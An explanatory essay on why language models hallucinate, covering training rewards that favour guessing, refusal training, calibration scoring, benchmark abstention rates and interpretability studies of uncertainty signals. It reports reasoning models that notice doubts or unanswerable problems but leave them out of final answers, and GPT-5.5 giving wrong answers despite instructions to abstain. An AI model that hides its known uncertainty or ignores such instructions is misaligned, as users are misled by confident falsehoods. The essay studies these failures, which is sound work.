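The working often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models detect that a problem has no solution but omit this from their answers. This fits a reward that depends on reaching an answer, because doubt in the working does not reduce the reward, but ending with "I don't know" earns none.

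The two reasoning models learned from worked solutions that other models had written, so they may have learned to always finish with an answer by imitating those solutions. This makes Tülu 3 the cleaner test of the reward. The results for OpenAI's o1, whose reasoning effort users can adjust, were mixed. The abstention counts are also imperfect, because a smaller language model classified the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

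All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, but later results are broadly similar. BullshitBench consists of 100 questions that sound plausible but make no sense, such as how switching from tabs to spaces in a company's code will affect customer retention. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026), GPT-5.5 clearly objected to about 45% of them. GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computation for reasoning, objected to about 35%.

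Reasoning can help on some tests. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that reasoning reduced hallucination overall on HalluHard, though DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one. HalluHard tests models in conversations about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, with two follow-up questions after each opening question. Models that reasoned more also wrote longer answers, which contained more claims that could be wrong. The effect of reasoning depends on the response a test requires. Reasoning may help a model to check a claim, but it doesn't help when the model should reject the question and training has always rewarded answering.

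### Training a model to decline

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta's developers tried to find out what their model didn't know and train it to say so. They took a passage from the pretraining text, had Llama 3 write a factual question about it, and put the question to the model several times. Llama 3 then checked its own answers for accuracy and rated how informative they were. If the answers were consistently informative and wrong, the developers had the model write a refusal and used it as the training example for that question.

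This addresses both the imitation of confident answers and the training on unknown facts. The examples now include refusals for the questions that this particular model gets wrong. A contractor couldn't write such examples without questioning the model first, because the contractor and the model don't necessarily lack the same knowledge.

Gekhman and colleagues measured the effect of a similar change. They took the set in which half the facts were unknown and replaced the answers to those facts with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the original model answered every test question and got 43.0% right. The retrained one answered only 58.7% of the questions, but it got 61.8% of those right. Out of every 100 questions, the results were therefore:

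| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the correct answers | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| Trained to say "I don't know" to unknown facts | 36 | 22 | 41 |

(The second row adds up to 99 because of rounding.) The retrained model gave about 35 fewer wrong answers and about 7 fewer right ones. After 50 passes, its accuracy on the questions it answered was still 61.8%, while the original model's had fallen to 38.8%.

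Most users would prefer the retrained model, but it scores lower under ordinary marking, with 36 points to the other model's 43. If each mistake loses a point, the retrained model scores 14 and the other −14. Any penalty above about a fifth of a point puts the retrained model ahead. A developer who chose between the two by accuracy would keep the one that guesses, which is an example of the problem that Kalai and colleagues describe.

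Refusal training of this kind is fairly crude because it treats a fact as unknown only if the model almost never gets it right. The model can still learn to answer a question that it gets right one time in ten. A reward for calibrated confidence would be more precise. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Damani and colleagues, *Beyond Binary Rewards*, on training models to reason about their uncertainty. One way to build such a reward is to have the model state its confidence, q, with its answer, and to subtract a penalty, the Brier score, from the usual mark. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong.

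Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it reports 100% confidence, it gains one point when right and loses one when wrong, so its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points. If it reports 60%, the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, which leaves 0.36 of the 0.6 points it can expect for correctness. No other stated confidence gives a higher expected reward. The scoring also encourages better answers, since with honest reporting the expected reward is the square of the chance of being right. Users or developers can then choose a confidence threshold and hide any answer below it.

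This works most naturally for questions with one checkable answer. A long reply contains many claims with different chances of being true, so a single confidence figure can't describe them all. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) applies calibration to longer answers.

### How often current models guess

The most informative figures come from *AA-Omniscience*, a test of short factual answers in which the model has no search tool. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, used an automated question writer to produce its 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. They tell the model to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

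The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a wrong answer subtracts one point, as it would with a threshold of 0.5. The published "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, so a rate of 86% doesn't mean that 86% of the model's answers are false.

The next table shows the published figures as shares of all questions. The 2025 figures come from Jackson and colleagues, the GPT-5.5 figure from The Decoder, and the others from leaderboards that Artificial Analysis published in 2026. Where a source gives only some of the numbers, the rest are calculated from the definitions. The calculated shares are accurate to within one or two percentage points, and the rates to within a few.

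| Model | Figures from | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Nov 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| GPT-5 (high) | Nov 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Mar 2026 | 56% | 40% | 4% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Mar 2026 | 55% | 22% | 23% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
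| Claude Fable 5.1 | Sep 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |

Models have become much more accurate, but no more likely to abstain when they can't answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 scored one point below the leader, GPT-6 Astra, on Artificial Analysis's September index, mostly by answering more questions correctly. On the questions it couldn't answer correctly, it still gave a wrong answer about three times out of four, more often than Claude 4.1 Opus had a year earlier.

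The way tests are graded also explains only part of the guessing, because results differ widely between developers that face the same leaderboards. In November 2025, the hallucination rate was 26% for one model and 81% for another. The tests may push every developer towards guessing, but developers evidently have a lot of freedom in how much their models guess.

Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google began giving to selected users in October 2026, has since raised the top score on version 1.1 of the test to 54. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called it the model least likely to hallucinate. The score doesn't establish that, because a model can score higher by knowing more without becoming more cautious. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) lists AA-Omniscience among the nine tests in the company's general Intelligence Index, which didn't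 include it a year earlier. A penalty for wrong answers now counts towards one of the rankings that developers advertise, which is the kind of change Kalai and colleagues proposed.

Some tests that look similar penalize wrong guesses less. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cleaned up an OpenAI test that had faulty answers and repeated questions, leaving 1,000 questions. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an F1 score of 55.6. F1 is the harmonic mean, a kind of average, of a model's accuracy on all questions and its accuracy on those it attempted. It takes some account of abstention, but one more guess raises the score whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current score. Gemini 2.5 Pro would therefore have gained by answering any question it was more than about 28% sure of.

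Tests with short questions also understate how often models hallucinate in longer answers. In The Decoder's figures for HalluHard, which cover whole conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and GPT-5.2 Thinking in 53.8%.

### The cost of declining too often

A useless model can easily have a low hallucination rate. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' September leaderboard was 1%, for a small model, MiniCPM5-1B. A program that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and an Omniscience Index of zero. That index score would have put it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025, but more than 40 points behind the leader by September 2026.

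A model that declines to answer also withholds some correct answers, about 7 in every 100 questions in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment. It may be possible to lose fewer. Between Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, accuracy fell by only one percentage point, while wrong answers fell from 40% to about 22% of all questions. Google may have changed many things between the two versions, so the comparison can't identify the cause, but it shows that a model can guess much less and still give nearly as many correct answers.

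When the models tested in *AbstentionBench* abstained, they were usually right to, so excessive abstention was not their main problem. Adding instructions that described when to abstain made them abstain more often, without a significant increase in unnecessary refusals.

How cautious a model should be depends on what the answer is for. A guess that is 60% likely to be right is fine in a pub quiz but dangerous when someone is choosing a drug dose. This is a reason to let the user or developer set how confident the model must be before it answers, but that only works if the model follows the setting. GPT-5.5 had instructions to abstain when it wasn't confident, yet on 86% of the questions it failed to get right, it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

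## Does a model carry an internal signal that it lacks an answer?

Training a model to decline the questions it gets wrong works well only if something inside the model distinguishes those questions from the ones it can answer. Karpathy suggests that the network probably has a neuron that represents uncertainty, but that this neuron isn't connected to the output until the model is trained on examples of refusals. If he is right, the signal should exist in a base model, before any refusal training, and changing it should make an assistant decline more or less often.

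The conjecture covers only some false answers. *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) sorts a model's responses to factual questions into four states. A model that has the relevant knowledge may state it or fail to state it, and a model that lacks the knowledge may admit this or invent an answer. Karpathy's neuron would lead a model that lacks the knowledge to admit this instead of inventing an answer, but it would not help a model that has the right answer stored and gives a wrong one.

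### Probes and interventions

As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token, and every layer updates the list. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these activations whether the model's answer is wrong. They ask the model many questions, record the activations and mark each answer right or wrong. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the answer is wrong. Training finds the weights that best fit the marked answers, and the researchers then test the probe on new questions.

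The usual score for a probe, AUROC, is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A probe's high score shows that the activations contain useful information, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have learned something that only tends to accompany errors, such as an obscure subject. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which probes reached high accuracy even on random control tasks.

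An intervention tests whether the information matters. Researchers change an activation while the model is running and see whether its behaviour changes. In one common version, called steering, they replace the list of activations x with

x + α × d

where d is a direction, meaning a particular pattern of increases and decreases across the list, and α sets the strength of the push. If this changes how often the model declines, and a random direction of the same size doesn't, then d probably influences refusal. A very strong push can also produce behaviour that would never occur normally, so the size of α matters.

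### Looking for uncertainty in the answers

Some methods need only the model's output. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) studied whether a model can predict if it knows an answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) cites that study along with later ones on models that fail a question when asked directly but answer it correctly when it is reworded or comes with a list of options.

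Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question several times. Another language model groups answers that imply each other. If p is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is the sum of −p × log₂ p over all the groups. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced the measure in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in 2024 to detect confabulations.

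Suppose a model answers a question about a made-up person ten times. It describes a novelist four times, a baseball player three times, a television character twice and a senator once. The shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is about 1.85 bits. Now suppose it gives the capital of Australia in ten different wordings, such as "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "Canberra, of course". All ten answers belong to one group, so the entropy is 0. Without the grouping, the entropy would be 3.3 bits, and the model would look very unsure even though it gave the same answer every time.

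Ten answers of "Sydney" would also have an entropy of 0, so finding a signal for consistent errors would require looking inside the model.

### How a familiar name suppresses refusal

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in Google's Gemma 2 models. They had the models complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

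Single neurons are hard to interpret because each one often has several unrelated functions. Ferrando and colleagues therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-describes the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept. The team compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown entities, then chose those that best separated the two across all four entity types. One was active on LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". Another was active on "Wilson Brown", "20 Angry Men", "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelled "Michael Joordan". The unknown-entity features were also more active on 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended.

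The autoencoder had learned its features from the base model, but they also affected refusal in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller chat model, with 2 billion weights, 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made it decline almost all of them, while removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly. In one example, though, it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had declined to discuss. These results support both parts of Karpathy's conjecture, since the signal existed in the base model and the chat model used it to decline.

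This evidence is limited because the pushes were about twice the overall size of the activations they modified, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked whether it was sure it knew a given entity, the model also leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, and steering changed this only slightly.

Ferrando and colleagues also found a likely way for the signal to affect the answer. Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information between tokens, and some of them fetch facts about an entity from the token where its name ends. These heads attended less to unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even to well-known names, which would make the facts harder to retrieve.

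Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) then described a more complete mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial assistant released in October 2024. Their paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced which features strengthen or weaken others as the model answers a prompt. They asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays, using a name it has no information about. As an assistant, it apologised and said it could find no record of him, but it guessed pickleball when given the same name in plain text, without the format of a conversation.

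The trace suggested that refusal is the assistant's default. The conversation format activates "can't answer" features whatever the question, and a name activates "unknown name" features unless something suppresses them. When the name is Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress both sets, and the model answers "basketball".

To test this, Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, and the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they inhibited those features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

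In their example of a natural error, the model was asked to name a paper by Karpathy and gave a famous one on image recognition that he didn't write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and a co-author of the study. Karpathy's name had activated several of the known-entity and known-answer features, though more weakly than Jordan's. When the researchers inhibited these features strongly enough, the model also declined the Karpathy question.

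In this mechanism, a signal of knowledge turns refusal off, whereas Karpathy imagined a signal of uncertainty turning it on. This difference helps explain why the model makes errors about people it has plenty of information on. Recognising a name is good evidence that the model can say something about the person, but not that it can recall a particular fact.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the published examples from those successes. They had to push the features by amounts that were large compared with the features' normal activity. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, so the circuit they found is only part of the mechanism.

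A signal about the particular answer would be more useful than one about the name. Ferrando and colleagues found a candidate in an earlier Gemma chat model by comparing its activations just before right and wrong answers. The best feature had an AUROC of 0.73, so given one right and one wrong answer, it would rank them the wrong way round about a quarter of the time. The feature is also active in ordinary text about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

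### Right answers that stay inside the model

A model may also fail to state an answer that its activations contain. Studies such as one by Orgad and colleagues, first released in 2024, often describe this as a gap between what a model knows and what it says. Ruscio and Thompson argue that "knows" is too vague to measure, because reasonable tests disagree about which facts a model has available. They ask the narrower question of whether the first token of the right answer can be decoded from the middle layers when the model goes on to choose another token.

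Ruscio and Thompson's simplest decoder, the logit lens, applies the model's own final step to the activations of an earlier layer, as if the computation had stopped there. The right token counts as readable if its best score in the middle layers is higher than those of up to eight decoys. For a question about a birthplace, the decoys are other people's birthplaces, so the right token can't score highest just because it is a city. They repeated the test with two trained decoders and compared one of them with a version trained on random labels. In open models with 1 to 8 billion weights, the right token remained readable in a substantial share of the failures.

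They explain these failures by the right token's margin, which is its score minus the highest score the model gives any other possible next token. If the right city scores 12 and a more common city scores 14, the margin is −2, so the model outputs the wrong city even though there is evidence for the right one.

Ruscio and Thompson then raised the activations' support for the right token to the level typical of the model's correct answers. This can also raise the rival token's score, because the two tokens' directions overlap. Suppose the right city starts at 12 and the rival at 14, and the change adds 3 points to the right city and 0.6 to the rival. The right city then scores higher, at 15 against 14.6. If the rival had started at 14.8, it would end at 15.4 and still score higher. In most of the models, the change corrected the first token in more than half of the failures, but most of the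 full answers were still wrong.

The success with first tokens is limited evidence about what caused the original error, because raising a token's score will often make the model output it whatever the cause. Ruscio and Thompson say that the edit does not independently test the cause. The experiments with rewording are more informative. The researchers found questions that a model answered correctly in one format and incorrectly in another, then copied activations from the successful run into the failing one. The copied activations carried support for the right answer, so the failing run had lacked some of the support that the model could produce for the same question.

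Neither result provides a warning that an answer is wrong. The researchers knew which token to look for and which way to push the model, but a user who asks where someone was born doesn't. Hidden knowledge might mean that a better prompt could help, but an assistant can't use it alone to decide when to decline.

### False recall that looks like true recall

Unfamiliar names leave a recognisable trace, but many errors concern familiar ones. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, whether or not it is true. Their example is a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama was born in Honolulu, but his name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. The model retrieves a real association and uses it to answer the wrong question. (Cheang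 and colleagues contrast this with the supposedly true statement that Obama studied in Chicago. He taught law there but studied elsewhere, so their own example shows how convincing the association is.)

To separate such errors from guesses, they gave 12,293 factual prompts to Llama 3 8B, then blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. They classed a wrong answer as an associated hallucination if blocking the name changed its prediction by more than the average for correct answers. They classed the other wrong answers as unassociated, meaning the name had relatively little influence on them.

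| | Number of answers | AUROC of detectors | Declined after refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | – | – |
| Associated hallucination | 1,406 | 0.48–0.69 | 33% |
| Unassociated hallucination | 7,381 | 0.86–0.93 | 82% |

The detectors had to tell each kind of error from correct answers. They worked well on errors that barely depended on the subject, but sometimes did no better than chance on errors driven by an association. In separate training runs, one for each kind of error, the model was trained to refuse the questions it got wrong and keep answering those it got right. These runs are the most direct test of Karpathy's remedy, since refusal examples can connect a signal to the output only if the signal exists. The training was much less effective for errors driven by an association than for those that barely depended on the subject.

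Associated errors made up 16% of all errors here, but the share depended on the subject's popularity, measured by visits to its Wikipedia page. About 1% of errors were associated for the least popular subjects, compared with about 29% for the most popular, where 14% of all answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. Someone who mostly asks about famous people will therefore encounter more of the errors that are hard to detect.

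The way Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors could exaggerate the resemblance between associated errors and correct answers. They classed errors as associated if they depended heavily on the subject, as correct answers do, so some similarity in that respect is expected. But they also disrupted the activations on the subject's name and on the last token of the prompt, which they had not used for sorting, and again found similar effects for both groups. They separated the two kinds of error with a threshold on a continuous scale, so a real error may fall anywhere between a pure guess and a strong false association.

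### Neurons associated with hallucination

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found small groups of neurons that predict false answers in six open models, whereas Karpathy spoke of a single neuron. The researchers asked each model each trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model wrote the words that contained the answer. To find the most useful neurons, they trained a probe on these measurements with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.

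Fewer than one neuron in a thousand remained. Probes using these neurons correctly classified 70% to 84% of answers to new trivia questions, compared with 56% to 68% for probes using the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The probes using the remaining neurons also did better on biomedical questions, which they had not been trained on.

Gao and colleagues then strengthened the neurons by up to three times. The models generally became more willing to accept false premises, follow misleading text, abandon correct answers when challenged and obey harmful requests, though the increase was not always steady. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode a tendency to comply, and that invented answers are one result. That tendency is a different signal from uncertainty about a fact. Still, probes trained on the assistants also predicted errors in the corresponding base models, which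 fits Karpathy's view that the relevant activity exists before fine-tuning.

On questions about things that don't exist, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B was right only 43% of the time, less often than the probe built from random neurons. Yet Ferrando and colleagues had found features for unknown entities in that same model, so the signal was probably available, but the probe, trained on trivia, had not learned to use it. A probe's failure on new data may therefore reflect a weakness in its training rather than the absence of a signal.

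Cavus and colleagues re-tested the neurons in two models with 4 billion weights, using stricter labels. Prediction worked again, but the results depended heavily on which questions they used to train the probe. These are the AUROC scores for the general-purpose model, Gemma 3 4B:

| Training questions | Tested on trivia | Tested on biomedicine | Tested on web queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
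| Biomedicine | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Web queries | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

The biomedical probe was nearly perfect on biomedical questions, but its accuracy was no better than chance when classifying individual trivia questions or web queries. It had probably learned something specific to the biomedical questions. The trivia probe transferred much better, so the choice of training questions matters, and a high score on one dataset is a poor guide to performance on another.

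The choice of neurons was even less stable. Cavus and colleagues selected 22 neurons across the three sets of questions, and 19 of them were strongly correlated with neurons that the probe had left out. When several neurons carry much the same information, this kind of probe keeps one more or less arbitrarily. Repeating the selection on resampled data often produced different neurons, and no neuron was selected for all three sets of questions. The information seems to be spread over many neurons, which counts against Karpathy's idea of a single neuron.

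Suppressing the selected neurons didn't make the models more accurate either. Gemma's accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, while suppressing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Cavus and colleagues take this to confirm that the neurons have a causal effect, but the effect is small, and they acknowledge that general damage to the model could explain it. Their marking method also counts a refusal as wrong, so accuracy could have fallen because the model declined more often. Counting refusals and false answers separately would show which increased.

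### Which errors carry a signal

The signal is clearest when a model makes errors about unfamiliar names. Base models already represent whether they recognise a name, and changing that representation affects whether an assistant declines to answer. Guesses that barely depend on the subject of the question are also fairly easy to detect from the model's activations. Karpathy's conjecture holds up well for these errors, except that the signal involves many neurons and mostly reflects familiarity.

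The same signal can be misleading when a model recognizes a name but lacks the requested fact. It suppressed the refusal that would have prevented Claude's error about Karpathy's papers. A feature that responds to uncertainty about the answer may sometimes help in such cases, but the one Ferrando and colleagues found is only moderately accurate.

The internal signal is weakest for false associations about well-known subjects. Detectors often classify these errors as correct recall, and semantic entropy also misses them if the model repeats the same false answer. These experiments don't rule out a subtler signal that a better probe could find. The models tested were also small or are now old, and the only commercial assistant among them dates from 2024. For this kind of error, checking the answer against a reliable document is safer than relying on the model's activations.

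## How does knowledge in the weights differ from information in the prompt?

Models use a document in the prompt much more reliably than one they saw only in pretraining. Karpathy compares knowledge in the weights to a vague recollection of something read a month ago, and the context window to working memory. He therefore advises users to include the text they care about in the prompt. A model can summarise the first chapter of *Pride and Prejudice* from its weights, but it does significantly better when the chapter is in the prompt.

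In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy attributed the haziness of knowledge in the weights to compression, because training reduces some 15 trillion tokens to a few billion weights. The comparison with human memory predicts fairly well whether the weights or the prompt will be more reliable, but it is less useful for predicting how each fails. A model may recall a fact perfectly when asked one way and not at all when asked the other way round. Models are also bad at keeping track of things that aren't written down, which people do all the time.

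Models can sometimes recall text word for word from their weights. For example, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B reproduces long passages of Wikipedia's article on zebras when given its first sentence. Karpathy attributes this to developers repeating high-quality sources such as Wikipedia several times during training.

### How a model consults earlier tokens

A model can easily use information in its context window because the attention heads in each layer can fetch information from any earlier token. Each head uses three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. The query represents what information would be useful at that point in the text. The key represents what the token can be matched on, and the value contains the information the token passes on when a query matches its key.

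To process a new token, a head multiplies the token's query by the key of each token so far, number by number, and adds up the products. This gives every token a score. (The head also divides the scores by a constant to keep them in a convenient range.) It then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of token i = exp(score of i) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all the tokens so far

The head's output is the average of the values, weighted by these shares.

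Suppose a prompt states that Orson Kovacs was born in Perth and ends with "Kovacs was born in". If there were only three earlier tokens, an attention head might score "Perth" 4, "Orson" 1 and "was" 0. The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so "Perth" gets about 94% of the attention. The head mostly passes on the value for "Perth", and later layers can use it to make "Perth" the most probable next token.

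The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software computes them once and stores them in the KV cache. Every token in the window has its own entries there, in every layer. Pretraining documents affected the model only by slightly changing weights that every other document also changed, and they have no entries in the cache.

### What 35 million measures

Patel tried to put a number on the difference, using the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. Each weight takes up 16 bits, so the weights occupy 1.12 trillion bits. Divided by 15 trillion training tokens, that is about 0.07 bits per token. (Some summaries of the interview misprint this as 0.7.)

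He put the cache at 320 kilobytes per token, which agrees with the dimensions in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The model has 80 layers, and each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, this comes to

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

or about 2.6 million bits. The cache therefore uses about 35 million times as much storage per token as the weights do. Karpathy's reply was "I kind of agree".

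The arithmetic is right, but it compares storage space, which is a poor measure of information. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to specify any one of them. The software computes all 2.6 million bits in the cache from the tokens and the weights, so the cache can't contain any information beyond what they already hold. The size of the cache also depends on engineering choices. This version of Llama 3 has 64 attention heads per layer, and groups of eight share one key and one value to save memory. If each head had its own, Patel's ratio would be eight times as large, or about 280 million, for the same prompt.

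The 17 bits are about 230 times the 0.07 bits. Even this understates the gap, because the weights can't use all of their storage for facts.

### How many facts fit in the weights

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much of that storage holds usable knowledge. They trained models from scratch on biographies of made-up people, which gave each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They drew the details at random, so they knew exactly how much information each one contained. A birth city chosen from 200 options, for example, contains log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. The place of work adds no information because it follows from the employer. One person's details total about 47 bits.

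Models trained on each fact about 1,000 times, in varied wording, stored about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight, across different model sizes and designs. With 100 exposures per fact, they stored about 1 bit per weight. Reducing the precision of the trained weights to 8 bits didn't lower the capacity, so much of a 16-bit weight's storage isn't needed for facts.

At 2 bits per weight, the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 could hold about 140 billion bits of factual knowledge, an eighth of its raw storage. That is about 0.009 bits per training token. A token in the prompt can carry up to 17 bits, or about 1,800 times as much. This ratio is much smaller than Patel's, but still large enough to explain why recall is patchy.

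An average per token doesn't show which facts a model stores. Web text repeats some facts thousands of times, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that useless text crowds out rare ones. When seven of every eight training tokens were junk, a model that saw each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as one trained without the junk. With 1,000 exposures, the reduction was only a factor of 1.3. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, reduced the twentyfold loss to a twofold one, even though no one told the model which source was useful.

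The figure of 2 bits depends on the test. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits in a related experiment with random labels. All three estimates are well below the 16 bits that a 16-bit weight takes up.

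Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text. Once there was more text than a model could memorise, it kept less about individual passages and learned more about general patterns. This may explain why vague recall in a model looks different from vague recall in a person. The model has lost the details but still has a very good sense of what such details usually look like, so it can replace them with plausible ones.

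In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) reports that in May 2024, GPT-4o could tell him that his old university ran a hacking contest called Hackergame, but it made up the names of the challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones from 2023.

Li also tested 93 open models on up to 1,400 questions about increasingly obscure facts. The share of correct answers rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in the number of weights. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although small models have become much better at reasoning. The results may exaggerate the effect of size because Li dropped questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong, which removed some of the evidence against the trend.

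### Facts that work in only one direction

A limited capacity would make recall patchy, but it wouldn't explain why a model can recall a fact perfectly and still fail when the question is turned round. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Some facts always gave the name first and others always gave the description first, in 30 different wordings each. The researchers then asked about them in both directions. In a separate test, they put the fact in the prompt and asked for it in reverse. These are the results for the largest model:

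| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse | Asked in reverse, fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% | 100% |

The model hadn't learned the reversed fact even partly. When the prompt described the director, the probability of Barrington's name was no higher than that of a random name from the training set. Training the model on other facts in both orders, to show that such sentences are reversible, didn't help.

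Berglund and colleagues suggest that the training step itself is the cause. When a model trains on the sentence about Barrington, the step makes the film title more probable after her name, but nothing in it makes her name more probable after the title. The order matters much less in the prompt, because an attention head can match the title in the question to the title in the earlier sentence and pick up information about her name from there.

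The effect also appears with real facts. GPT-4 could name a parent of a well-known celebrity 79% of the time. Given the name of one of those parents, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. For instance, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. GPT-4's developers may have trained it to protect people's privacy, which would lower the second figure, but base models with no such training showed the same gap.

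Later experiments support this explanation. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with Gemini 1.5 Flash. After fine-tuning, the model's accuracy on reversed facts was close to zero, because it always chose names it had learned to produce as answers. With the entire training set in the prompt, it was nearly perfect. The researchers then gave a model the facts in its prompt, had it write out reversals and other inferences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. This raised accuracy on reversed facts to a similarly high level.

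The one exception they found was that fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge about 110 categories of animals and objects, all with nonsense names. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may also have learned that eagles have wings, and can use that to infer that eagles are birds.

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), a controlled study of invented relations, found that models understood what an inverse relation is but still failed to recall facts in the order they hadn't seen in training. Training on both orders largely removed the difference in recall, so word order explains the failure better than a lack of logic does.

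Developers can therefore change the training text. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) added sentences that link a name to itself, which raised accuracy on reversed family relations from zero to nearly 50%.

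These remedies may only give the model a second fact to remember. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined the internal representations of models that had learned to answer in both directions. Their measurements showed little sign of a single representation of each fact and fit two separate entries better. They also found that a model answers the reversed question correctly only if training makes it predict the name that the question asks for.

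These researchers studied models they could train themselves, so their results don't show how often the commercial assistants of 2026 fail this way. An assistant's training text probably contains most famous facts in both orders, which would hide the problem. Golovneva and colleagues point out that the problem should remain for rare facts however much text developers collect, because many of those facts appear in only one order.

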